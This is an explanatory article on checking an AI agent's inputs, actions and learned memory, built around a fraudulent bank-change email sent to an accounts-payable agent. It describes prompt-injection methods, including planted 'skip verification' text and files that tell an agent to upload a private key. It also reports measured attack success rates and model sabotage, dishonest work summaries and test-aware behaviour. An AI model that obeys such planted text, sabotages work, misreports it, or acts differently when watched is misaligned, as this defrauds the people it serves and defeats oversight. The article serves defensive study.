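# Distributed verification of inputs, actions and learned updates in AI agents

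## The parts of an AI agent and what it means to check them

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information, uses a model to interpret it and choose actions, and carries those actions out through software tools or motors. In most agents today, this model, the central reasoner, is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, passes inputs to it, runs the tools and keeps records from one task to the next.

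Distributed verification means placing separate checks on an agent's inputs, its actions and what it learns, instead of leaving all the checking to the central reasoner. Whether the central reasoner could do the job alone is disputed. For example, a company could use these checks on an accounts-payable agent that reads the invoices suppliers send by email, looks up each supplier, pays the bill and remembers the supplier's bank details for next time.

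### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then either gives the user a final answer, which ends the loop, or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

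The accounts-payable agent might take four passes to handle one invoice. The model requests the newest email, and the harness adds the invoice to the prompt. The model then requests the supplier's record, then a payment, and finally reports the payment to a clerk. The model only produces text describing the payment, and the harness carries it out, so other software can intervene between the two steps. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the company's agent toolkit, describes "hooks", which are functions that intercept a tool call before it runs and can change or block it. If a hook blocks a call, the model receives the rejection as a tool result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

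Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the loop in symbols, with memory included. At step *t* the agent collects an observation *o*ₜ from its environment *E* and retrieves relevant entries from its memory *M*. The model proposes an action on the basis of both. A set of verifiers *V* turns the proposal into a validated action *a*ₜ, the harness executes it, and the memory changes:

*a*ₜ ← Validate(*V*, proposed action)

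*M*ₜ₊₁ ← Update(*M*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

Validation happens once, between proposal and execution. The observation enters both the model and the memory update unvalidated. If *o*ₜ contains a false account number, *V* can block the payment, but the number can still end up in memory. Xu argues that safety measures have to cover retrieval and tool outputs as well as actions, but the equations include validation only for actions.

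### What the agent keeps

The memory update belongs to a second, slower loop. *Agentic Design Patterns* (Dao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into subsystems for perception, reasoning, action and learning. Feedback from actions goes to the learning subsystem, which sends revised knowledge and strategies back to the reasoning subsystem. A learned update is any lasting change in the agent that comes from experience.

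Older research on continual learning mostly assumed that such changes happened during training, before anyone used the system, and that they were stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift away from both assumptions. Agents now also learn after deployment and store what they learn in the harness, either in memory or in skills and prompts. Together with the weights, that makes three carriers of learned changes.

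Memory is the simplest part. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula in which the model's output depends on the current observation and whatever a query retrieves from the memory store, while the weights stay fixed. An entry therefore has no effect until a query retrieves it. For example, a supplier's stored account number enters the prompt only when that supplier's next invoice arrives, and it then influences the payment. A person can find the entry, read it and delete it.

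Skills and prompts are written procedures, so they affect more tasks than a single fact does. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) examines agents that use feedback to revise a skill in plain language, store it and retrieve it for later tasks. In a programming agent, a repair rule learned from one kind of bug can be added to prompts for quite different tasks. Tests on the tasks seen so far won't cover task types that haven't appeared yet. The accounts-payable agent might learn from one honest supplier that a change of bank details is fine if it comes with a valid invoice, and then apply that rule to every supplier.

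An agent can store a learned update in weights instead of text. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) introduces a method in which an agent writes experience into a small set of extra weights while it works, so that the experience influences later decisions without going back into the prompt. A reviewer then has no entry to read and can find out what the agent has learned only by testing its behaviour.

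An update can also move between carriers. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that trains extra weights on its stored experience and then drops the matching records from retrieval, but only for skills that pass a test. The test compares the updated model without the records against the original model with them, on examples held back from training. This is an acceptance test, a procedure that decides whether to keep a learned update. It measures whether the model has learned the lesson, not whether the lesson was true. If the agent had logged a payment to a fraudster as a success, a model that had learned to repeat the payment could pass.

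### A false change of bank details

Suppose a supplier's real bank account ends in 4471. An email that appears to come from the supplier arrives with a plausible invoice and a notice that the company has changed banks. The new account ends in 9026 and belongs to a fraudster.

The fraudster can write this email with only a false statement, or can add text aimed at the model, for instance that the finance department has already approved the change and that the agent should skip verification. The added text is a prompt injection, which is text planted in data that a model reads and may follow as if it were an instruction from the user. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls the injection indirect when the text arrives in material the agent consumes while working, and direct when it arrives in the user's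 own turn.

They trace the weakness to commands and data sharing one channel. Databases had the same problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Programmers solved it by setting the structure of each query before inserting the user's input. That solution isn't available for prompts, because natural language has no grammar that marks which sentences are commands. Even a perfect solution wouldn't stop the plain version of the email, because it contains no command. Suppliers do change banks, and the agent has to act on some of these notices. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks like this, where the agent must take real action based on untrusted content, as the deepest open problem in the area.

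The harness can track where 9026 came from. A provenance label is a tag that records the origin of a piece of data and how far it may be trusted. In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues use, the system prompt and the user's direct input count as trusted. Everything else counts as untrusted, including emails, web pages, tool results and the agent's own stored memory. The label has to stay attached as the number moves around, which takes some care. Codex, for example, replaces a long history with a shorter stand-in once it passes a length limit, and a summary can easily keep a number but lose its source. The initial label can also be wrong. If a clerk pastes the fraudulent email into the chat, the harness labels it as trusted user input.

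The company can stop the error at three points.

| Point | Evidence to hand | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the email | Sender, wording, provenance label | Genuine notices look much the same |
| Making the payment | Payee, amount, account number, account on file | The account on file may already be wrong |
| Storing the new number | Old number, new number, source of the change | No money moves, so the step looks harmless |

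A check at payment has the most concrete evidence to work with. It can compare account 9026 with account 4471, hold the payment and have a clerk phone the supplier on a number from the company's files. But the agent may store the new account number weeks earlier, when the notice arrives without a bill to pay. If 9026 has already replaced 4471 in memory, the payment check compares the account on the invoice with the one in memory and finds a match. The check works as designed, but the fraudster gets the money. A payment check that relies on the agent's memory therefore also needs a reliable check on what gets stored there.

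### Kinds of check and their errors

A check is a procedure that accepts, rejects, alters or holds an input, action or update, and that sits outside the step it examines. A model that rereads its own plan before acting is therefore not a check. Some checks form a rule layer, which consists of fixed code or patterns and uses no model output, such as "Hold any payment to an account that differs from the supplier file." Others use a judge, a language model that examines another component's inputs, actions or updates. A judge can handle wording that no programmer foresaw, but it also reads the attacker's text, so a prompt injection can work on the judge too, as Narisetty and colleagues point out.

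Either kind of check can fail in two ways. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Because these rates have different denominators, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught frauds when fraud is rare. Suppose the company receives 10,000 emails a month, 10 of them fraudulent. A check with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% stops 9 frauds but also blocks about 100 genuine emails. Only about one in twelve blocked emails is a fraud, and someone has to sort through the rest.

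A detector with high published scores can still miss many attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite one, Attention Tracker, that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another test set. It missed every attack from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs attacks to get past it.

The timing of a check matters separately from its accuracy. A check before an event can prevent it, while monitoring afterwards can only find it and perhaps help to repair the damage. Xu lists payments among the high-risk, irreversible actions that call for extra verification or human confirmation before they run. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder considered designs that reliably record a breach without preventing it. These can be enough where the owner can make the loss harmless, as when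 an army learns that the enemy has its plan and draws up another. They noted that computer systems rarely used this approach, partly because a clever attacker can erase the traces. For the accounts-payable agent, whether finding an error afterwards is enough depends on the event. A clerk can delete 9026 from memory without loss if they find it before the next invoice, but has to ask a bank for the money back if they find the payment a day after it was made.

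Some checks only compare an event with a written rule. Any two clerks checking whether an account matches the one on file would give the same answer. Other checks require a judgement of intent, such as whether the supplier really wants its money sent elsewhere, and no field in the payment request contains the answer. A written rule can still force someone to find out, for example by requiring a phone call before any change of account. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this kind of rule a "prescript", which people must follow before they get access and which creates an opportunity for human judgement about whether access is needed.

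A check that runs as fixed code can still depend on a language model's judgement, though. Progent, a system that checks each tool call an agent makes, enforces its policy with fixed code, but in the configuration that Narisetty and colleagues tested, a language model writes the policy and can revise it during a task.

### The reference monitor and three design principles

The idea of enforcing rules from outside an untrusted program is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried that a user with legitimate access might write hostile programs. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user or program may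 do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. The accounts-payable agent would have a row with "read" under the mailbox and "pay" under the bank.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism and gave a reason for each:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch off the protection.
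- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can run without it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The report applied these to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that limit whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, for example to read or write files. The mechanism was therefore not always in use. The operating system itself, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to verify as the monitor, and testers had already broken into it several times.

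Similar gaps are easy to find in agents. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, so they are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

Anderson also made clear that the concept assumes, but does not ensure, that the system has positively identified every user and that communications between users and the system are properly protected. The false bank notice exploits these assumptions. The agent has permission to pay suppliers, so a monitor that checks only whether the agent may make payments would approve a transfer to 9026. To stop it, the policy would have to specify which accounts are the supplier's, and someone would have to establish that by other means.

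Saltzer and Schroeder drew up eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Three apply directly to agents. One of these, complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An agent relies on such a result when it acts on a memory entry that reads "supplier verified in March".

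Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The accounts-payable agent needs to read the supplier file and make payments, but it doesn't need to change the bank details in that file. If the company withholds that permission, changes go through a clerk, so the agent can't respond to an email by altering the details used to check payments.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless some condition permits it. This makes design mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a permission-based system tends to block something legitimate, and users soon complain, whereas a mistake in a system based on prohibitions tends to let something through, which nobody may notice in normal use. Anthropic's toolkit follows the principle in its default mode, where the harness denies a tool call if no rule allows it and the developer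 has supplied no approval function. FIDES, a system that attaches trust labels to an agent's data, departs from the principle. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in its deployed form, data that a developer forgot to label counts as trusted. If inbound email were left unlabeled, 9026 would be trusted as much as the company's own records.

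## Can one central reasoner govern the whole agent?

An agent needs something like a reference monitor only if its central reasoner can't do the checking itself. People who argue about this often conflate three things that a designer can centralise: reasoning, policy and enforcement.

### Reasoning, policy and enforcement

Reasoning is central when one component interprets the inputs and chooses the actions. Policy is central when one set of rules determines what the agent may do. Enforcement is central when every input, action and update must pass through one mechanism that applies those rules. In the accounts-payable agent, the language model does the reasoning. The policy is the finance department's rule that a clerk must phone the supplier before any change of account. The enforcement is the software that holds the payment until the clerk logs the call.

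A company that only writes the phone rule into the prompt gives all three jobs to the model. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving policy and enforcement out of the model. It describes an operating system for agents in which every interaction between the agent and the outside world must pass through one layer outside the model. This layer establishes who is acting, labels untrusted content before it enters the prompt and carries the labels into memory. It also compares what a tool does on the computer with what the agent had permission to do.

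In their example, a team of software agents includes one that reviews proposed code and another that deploys approved code. An attacker hides an injection in a comment on some code. The reviewing agent reads it and stores a poisoned summary, which the deploying agent later retrieves as trusted context before releasing malicious code. A filter at any one of these steps could miss the problem, but a label that followed the comment through every step would give the deploying agent a reason to stop.

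Someone can therefore oppose letting the central reasoner govern the agent alone and still want a good deal of centralisation. AgentKernel centralises more policy and enforcement than most agents do today, but the model still interprets the task. Zou and colleagues support it with design arguments and comparisons, which don't show how often it would stop an attack. AgentKernel is also hard to reconcile with Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify, because a layer that has to reduce the risk in untrusted prose must interpret that prose somehow.

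### The case for the central reasoner

A payment check receives only a payee, an amount and an account number. The central reasoner can also take into account that a clerk mentioned the supplier's new bank this morning, that the invoice matches an order and that the payment completes a requested task. Because the check has less context, it will block some payments that are obviously fine and approve some obviously odd ones.

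Rules are also a poor substitute for understanding what people want. Nobody can list in advance everything that makes a change of bank details suspicious. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a policy becomes a definite set of forbidden outputs only once someone specifies it. A language model can apply a policy like "don't pay anyone the company wouldn't want to pay" without such a specification, though imperfectly.

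Separate checks can also disagree. An input filter might discard a genuine notice of new bank details as suspicious, after which the payment check blocks the supplier's next invoice because the account doesn't match. A central reasoner that saw both the notice and the invoice would have avoided this. Zou and colleagues describe a similar weakness in current agents, whose filters, memory stores and policy engines are loosely connected packages with incompatible provenance labels. They propose a shared layer, but this weakness is an equally good reason to use a central reasoner.

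Finally, stronger models resist manipulation better, and this resistance has improved quickly. If that continues, a company that builds elaborate checks now may be spending money on a problem that the next model mostly solves.

An older argument from computer networking seems to support the same conclusion. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), by Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark, uses the example of copying a file from one computer to another. The disk can misread the file, software can garble it, and the network can lose or alter parts of it. Even a perfect network would leave the other faults, so the receiving computer has to test the finished copy against a checksum, a short number calculated from the original, and request the file again if they don't match. Checks along the way can save time by catching some errors sooner, but they can't replace the one at the end.

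The paper describes programmers who learned this from a failure. Their network checked each packet of data on every link, but not while the packet sat in the computers between links. One of those computers swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. Repeated transfers corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

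For agents, this is a good argument against relying on a string of partial filters with no complete check after them. It favours the central reasoner only if the reasoner is the endpoint, and for a payment it isn't. The payment is right if the money reaches the supplier, and only the supplier and its bank know whether it did. Phoning the supplier is the closest equivalent to comparing checksums. In the file example, the receiver can also easily retry, which often isn't true of payments, so a partial check before the money leaves is more useful than it would be in a network.

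### Telling instructions from data

The case against rests on four requirements. To govern the whole agent adequately, a central reasoner would have to tell instructions from data, notice its own errors, know whether its inputs are true, and remain a sound judge while learning changes it. If it falls seriously short on any of these, something else has to compensate.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) proves a limit on how well shared-embedding models can separate instructions from data. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a vector, its embedding. In a shared-embedding model, the standard kind, the same function converts the company's instructions and the supplier's email, and the resulting vectors are not labeled with their source.

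The theorem concerns a property that Pant and colleagues call semantic-faithful control. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, and let *u* and *u′* be two pieces of untrusted text with the same meaning. The property requires that

*u* ≡ *u′* ⇒ Control(*s*, *u*) = Control(*s*, *u′*)

where Control covers decisions to refuse, to use a tool, to apply a particular policy or to write to memory. The content of an email may affect whether the agent pays, but a string of meaningless characters at the end of it may not.

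The proof has three parts. One gives the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when it tries to recover the source of a vector, if trusted and untrusted text are equally common:

*P** = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best classifier would get 5% of cases wrong. Another part shows that untrusted text reaches the model's control decisions, since a model that gave the email no weight couldn't process the invoice in it. The remaining part is that training covers only finitely many of the endless forms the same content can take, including other languages, odd characters and encoded text. Correct behaviour on the forms covered in training therefore doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude from these three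 parts that no mechanism working only inside the shared pipeline can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

The assumption that the distributions overlap is safe for single tokens, because a token such as "the" enters the model as the same vector wherever it appears. In three tokenizers, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in user messages. The assumption is less safe deeper in the model, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues measured the distance between system prompts and user messages in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The distance grew in the early layers and partly shrank by the last. But their statistic can't establish overlap, because two distributions can be close without overlapping.

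The proof also contains a slip near the end, where it goes from "training doesn't guarantee the same decision" to "the decisions differ". This doesn't invalidate the stated theorem, which only denies a guarantee, but a theorem that only denies a guarantee is weaker than it sounds. By similar reasoning, no finite set of training examples guarantees that a model will always add two numbers correctly.

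The theorem gives no failure rate. In the accompanying experiment, Pant and colleagues gave two small models a financial-services prompt with strict refusal rules and tried five kinds of injection, but both models refused every harmful request. The injections changed the length and wording of some answers, so untrusted text did influence the output, but the experiment doesn't show that it could have caused a transfer of money.

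Some designs fall outside the theorem, such as an external policy engine that decides on tool use or memory writes and that the model does not control. Others change the model itself. For example, ASIDE gives instruction tokens and data tokens different embeddings from the first layer on. A future central reasoner built this way might fall outside the theorem, so the result applies to a kind of model rather than to central reasoning in general.

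The theorem also applies to many checks. A judge that is an ordinary language model also reads the email through shared embeddings, so it has no guarantee either. Nor does fixed code that releases a payment whenever the model fills in "approved: yes".

### How often injections succeed

Measured attack success rates vary widely with the model, the task and the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The model must therefore have been much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others, where repeated attempts kept failing.

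The task mattered even more for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

More recent models do much better. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency's reading of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.8%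 for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for injections typed directly into the chat but a higher one for attacks through tools and external content, which is how a fraudster would reach the accounts-payable agent. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, gives rates of up to 75.6% at 100 attempts for earlier Gemini models, though these come from a competitor. All these figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and rates have changed so much between releases that the figures are a poor guide to the newest models' performance.

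The trend is evidence for the central reasoner, but zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also look for whatever works and repeat it, rather than choosing attacks at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

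The developers don't rely on the model alone. Narisetty and colleagues note that OpenAI has said injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* addresses a somewhat different problem, misuse for hacking, and describes a combination of the model's own refusals, separate classifiers and later detection.

### Noticing its own errors

Even without an attack, the model can misread an account number ending in 4471 as 4417 and draft a payment with the wrong number. If it rereads the draft, the same misreading can make the number look right.

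Early tests of self-review were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% because the model changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier output. Models often corrected the error when it came from the user but not when it appeared to be their own. Across 14 models, the average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise the errors but didn't check for them. This is encouraging for the central reasoner because training can teach a model to check. Tsui found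 that models trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of their work already did this to some extent.

A governor also has to report the errors it detects. Digital Applied cites a test of how honestly models summarise their coding work, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Fable 5, a model of the same year, did so 4.6% of the time. But a model can still honestly report a mistake as a success if it never detected the mistake.

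Monitoring the model's reasoning from outside helps, but only when the model writes that reasoning out. In another test from the same system card, a monitor with access to Fable 5's written reasoning caught all of its sabotage. When the model stopped writing out its reasoning, the monitor missed 9.2% of the sabotage.

A misread account number has a simpler remedy. The model can call a tool that uses fixed code to compare the number on the invoice with the one on file, digit by digit. The model then only has to call the tool, and a rule in the harness can run the comparison before every payment even if the model doesn't. A second language model is a less certain remedy, since models often make the same mistakes.

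### Knowing whether the inputs are true

A model that never followed an injected command and never misread a digit could still send money to the fraudster. The agent could have exactly the same email, supplier records and memory whether the supplier has really moved to account 9026 or a fraudster wrote the email. With identical information, a deterministic model will take the same action in both cases and get one of them wrong. A more intelligent model would have the same problem. Semantic-faithful control doesn't solve it either, because it allows the email's meaning to affect the decision, and the false account number is part of that meaning.

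The formula for the lowest possible error applies here too, with genuine and fraudulent emails in place of trusted and untrusted vectors. As the fraudster's imitation improves, TV approaches 0 and the error approaches one half.

The model can investigate by consulting a business register, searching past correspondence or asking a clerk to phone the supplier. An agent that does this will catch frauds that a passive one misses. But the model decides whether to investigate based on the same email, which the fraudster can write to make enquiries seem unnecessary. A rule outside the model ensures that the clerk makes the call even when the model is confident.

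The roboticist Rodney Brooks had a more radical response to the problem of relying on an internal model of the world. In the usual robot design, perception built a model of the surroundings, a planner reasoned about the model, and the motors carried out the plan. An error in the model could therefore affect every later step. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks instead divided the work into layers, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. The lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next wandered about, and a higher one explored. Higher layers could override signals in the lower ones, but the lower ones kept working without them.

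*Intelligence without Representation* (1991) went further and rejected a central model of the world, arguing that a robot can sense the world directly instead. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from offices. Once Herbert had driven up to a can, the arm's controller sensed that the wheels had stopped and extended the arm, without a command from any central program.

Brooks argues against central reasoning itself, which AgentKernel keeps, and it is doubtful how far his argument extends to office work. The robot Herbert could sense whether its wheels were turning, but no sensor shows who owns a bank account. Herbert's job also required no language and little planning. Brooks's preference for fresh information over stored information does carry over. Calling a supplier is slow and expensive, but it gives the agent fresh information instead of relying on its memory.

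### Judging while learning

Suppose a manager asks the agent to review its learned rule that a valid invoice justifies a change of bank details. If the harness has already retrieved that rule into the prompt, the rule influences the agent's review of it. Zou and colleagues' example has the same problem, because the agent that releases the code has a poisoned summary in its trusted context. These scenarios are plausible, but they are not measurements, and there is less direct evidence that learning impairs an agent's judgement than there is evidence on injection.

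If the agent stores its lessons as text, the fix is fairly easy. The weights haven't changed, so the company can run a copy of the model without the memory and ask it to assess the rule. If the lessons are in the weights, the company can keep an older copy to do this. Either arrangement may work well, but only if the agent can't alter the copy. The copy is then a check outside the central reasoner, even though it's the same model.

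The company could also let the agent learn, then retest its judgement after each change. This becomes harder if the model behaves differently during tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the reviewing system concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and had let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so it's hard to say how far to discount the results. The audit also compared separately trained models, not one agent before and after learning on the job.

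### Perfect and adequate judges

If the central reasoner can't be a perfect judge, a better judge could check its outputs. Amer and colleagues examined whether any such judge could be perfect. They define a policy as a set *B* of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a computable procedure that blocks or passes each output. A guard is exact if it blocks everything in *B* and passes everything else. Their main theorem is that, if the model can produce every finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if *B* is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a string belongs to it.

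An algorithm that decides *B* can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard provides an algorithm for deciding *B*. To check whether a string is forbidden, the algorithm tries prompts and random seeds one after another until the model produces the string, then checks whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every string.

An algorithm can check any output against a list of banned phrases, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can classify every program correctly. This follows from Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a payment to a fraudster is added after the last step of a program that makes no payments, the new program pays the fraudster exactly when the original would stop. A guard that could identify every harmful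 program without error could therefore also solve Turing's problem. For any undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless outputs.

The limit also holds for a guard that is a language model, since a language model is a computable procedure. Building the restraint into the central reasoner doesn't avoid the limit, because if a model never produced a harmful program, there would be infinitely many harmless programs it couldn't produce either. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer several judges to one.

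It also implies little about any particular product. Real models have a maximum output length, so their possible outputs are finite and an exact guard exists in principle, though perhaps nobody could build it. Even infinitely many errors can be extremely rare in use. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and has as small a probability as desired of blocking a harmless one, though there may be no general method for finding it.

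An attacker doesn't follow a fixed pattern of use, so a low average error isn't enough. If an attacker makes a share *α* of the requests and succeeds with probability *σ*, and each success costs at least *λ*, the expected loss per request is at least *α* × *σ* × *λ*. If 10 of the company's 10,000 monthly emails are frauds, and each has a 2% chance of succeeding and costing $50,000, the expected loss is $1 per email, or $10,000 a month. A judge with this record may be adequate, depending on what the company would lose with human clerks and what better protection would cost. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such requirements as a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified adversary.

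A monitor that sees every action and can stop it before it happens can still enforce a ban on specified actions without error, even though no guard can always predict from a program's text whether it will take those actions. For example, the accounts-payable agent's payment software can hold every transfer to an account that no clerk has confirmed. An email that persuades the model would then not be enough to get the money sent, though the fraudster might still deceive the clerk.

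## Checking what the agent takes in

A hold on unconfirmed accounts stops the payment to 9026 at the last moment. The company can also check the email when it arrives, before its contents influence anything. But whether an email is safe depends on several things, each of which needs different evidence.

### Four questions about an input

Checking an email that appears to come from a supplier means asking whether the supplier sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether its content is true, and whether it contains instructions aimed at the agent. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, use "input integrity" for both the quality and the authenticity of incoming data, but an email that did come from the supplier can still contain false information.

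A digital signature can establish where a message came from and whether it was altered. The sender's computer calculates the signature from the message and a secret key, and the recipient's computer tests it with a matching public key. If someone changes one digit of the account number, the test fails. But the signature only shows that somebody with access to the key signed exactly this message. If the fraudster has broken into the supplier's mailbox, the supplier's own mail server signs the false notice, which passes the checks for both source and alteration.

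Checking whether the notice is true requires evidence from outside the message. Schneier and Ottenheimer recommend using different input channels to cross-check data. For a change of bank details, the clerk's phone call provides this check. An incoming call wouldn't be enough, because criminals can now clone voices.

The plain version of the fraudster's email contains no instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious data separately from indirect prompt injection, and one of its examples is an attacker supplying false values for financial parameters.

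| Email | From the supplier's mailbox? | Unaltered? | True? | Free of orders to the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False notice from a lookalike address | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Real invoice with the account number changed on the way | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| False notice from the supplier's hacked mailbox | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Real notice that tells software to skip verification | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

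The last email could come from an honest but impatient supplier. The agent still shouldn't obey it.

### Detecting injected orders

Injection classifiers screen only for injected instructions. A classifier, often a small language model, estimates how likely each incoming text is to contain one, and the harness blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Other tools remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DataFilter, which uses the user's instruction to decide what to keep.

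Ordinary business email causes false alarms because it is full of instructions. "Please disregard our previous invoice" is harmless but looks like a typical attack. The NotInject test set measures this problem with harmless prompts that contain words common in injections.

A classifier may also lack information about the agent's purpose. As Copty and colleagues point out, a security agent may have good reason to analyse an injection that a travel agent should never follow. Their filter, which they gave a profile of the agent's purpose, tools and limits, protected the agent in 85% of cases, compared with 78% for DataFilter.

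Attackers who adapt to a defence do much better than standard tests suggest. Narisetty and colleagues cite experiments by Nasr and colleagues on twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, including the detectors PromptGuard and Model Armor. The programmer Simon Willison argues that even a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through (Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A classifier can still be useful against fraudsters who send the same email to thousands of companies without adapting it.

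In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often injections succeed when an agent works on a whole computer. They gave agents 40 tasks, such as debugging and setting up software, in isolated systems where the agent could run one shell command per turn. They wrote 56 attacks and hid them in file names, file contents, settings, terminal output and archives. The injected instructions included uploading a private key and creating an administrator account.

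Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without defences, injections influenced the agent in an average of 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model, and 15.4% according to fixed checks for traces of the attack, such as a modified file. Rates by model ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, but the lowest, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that a spending limit cut short. GPT-5 followed injections in 26.3% of runs and completed the user's task in 94.3%, so a user who looked only at the finished work could easily have missed the attack.

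These rates don't carry over directly to other agents. The models are several releases old, and when Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, which have different harnesses, only 22.4% succeeded again. The judge also missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied, though that sample deliberately included many disputed cases.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which the agents were especially vulnerable.

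| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | A classifier blocks suspicious text | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | A classifier blocks suspicious text | 43.8% |
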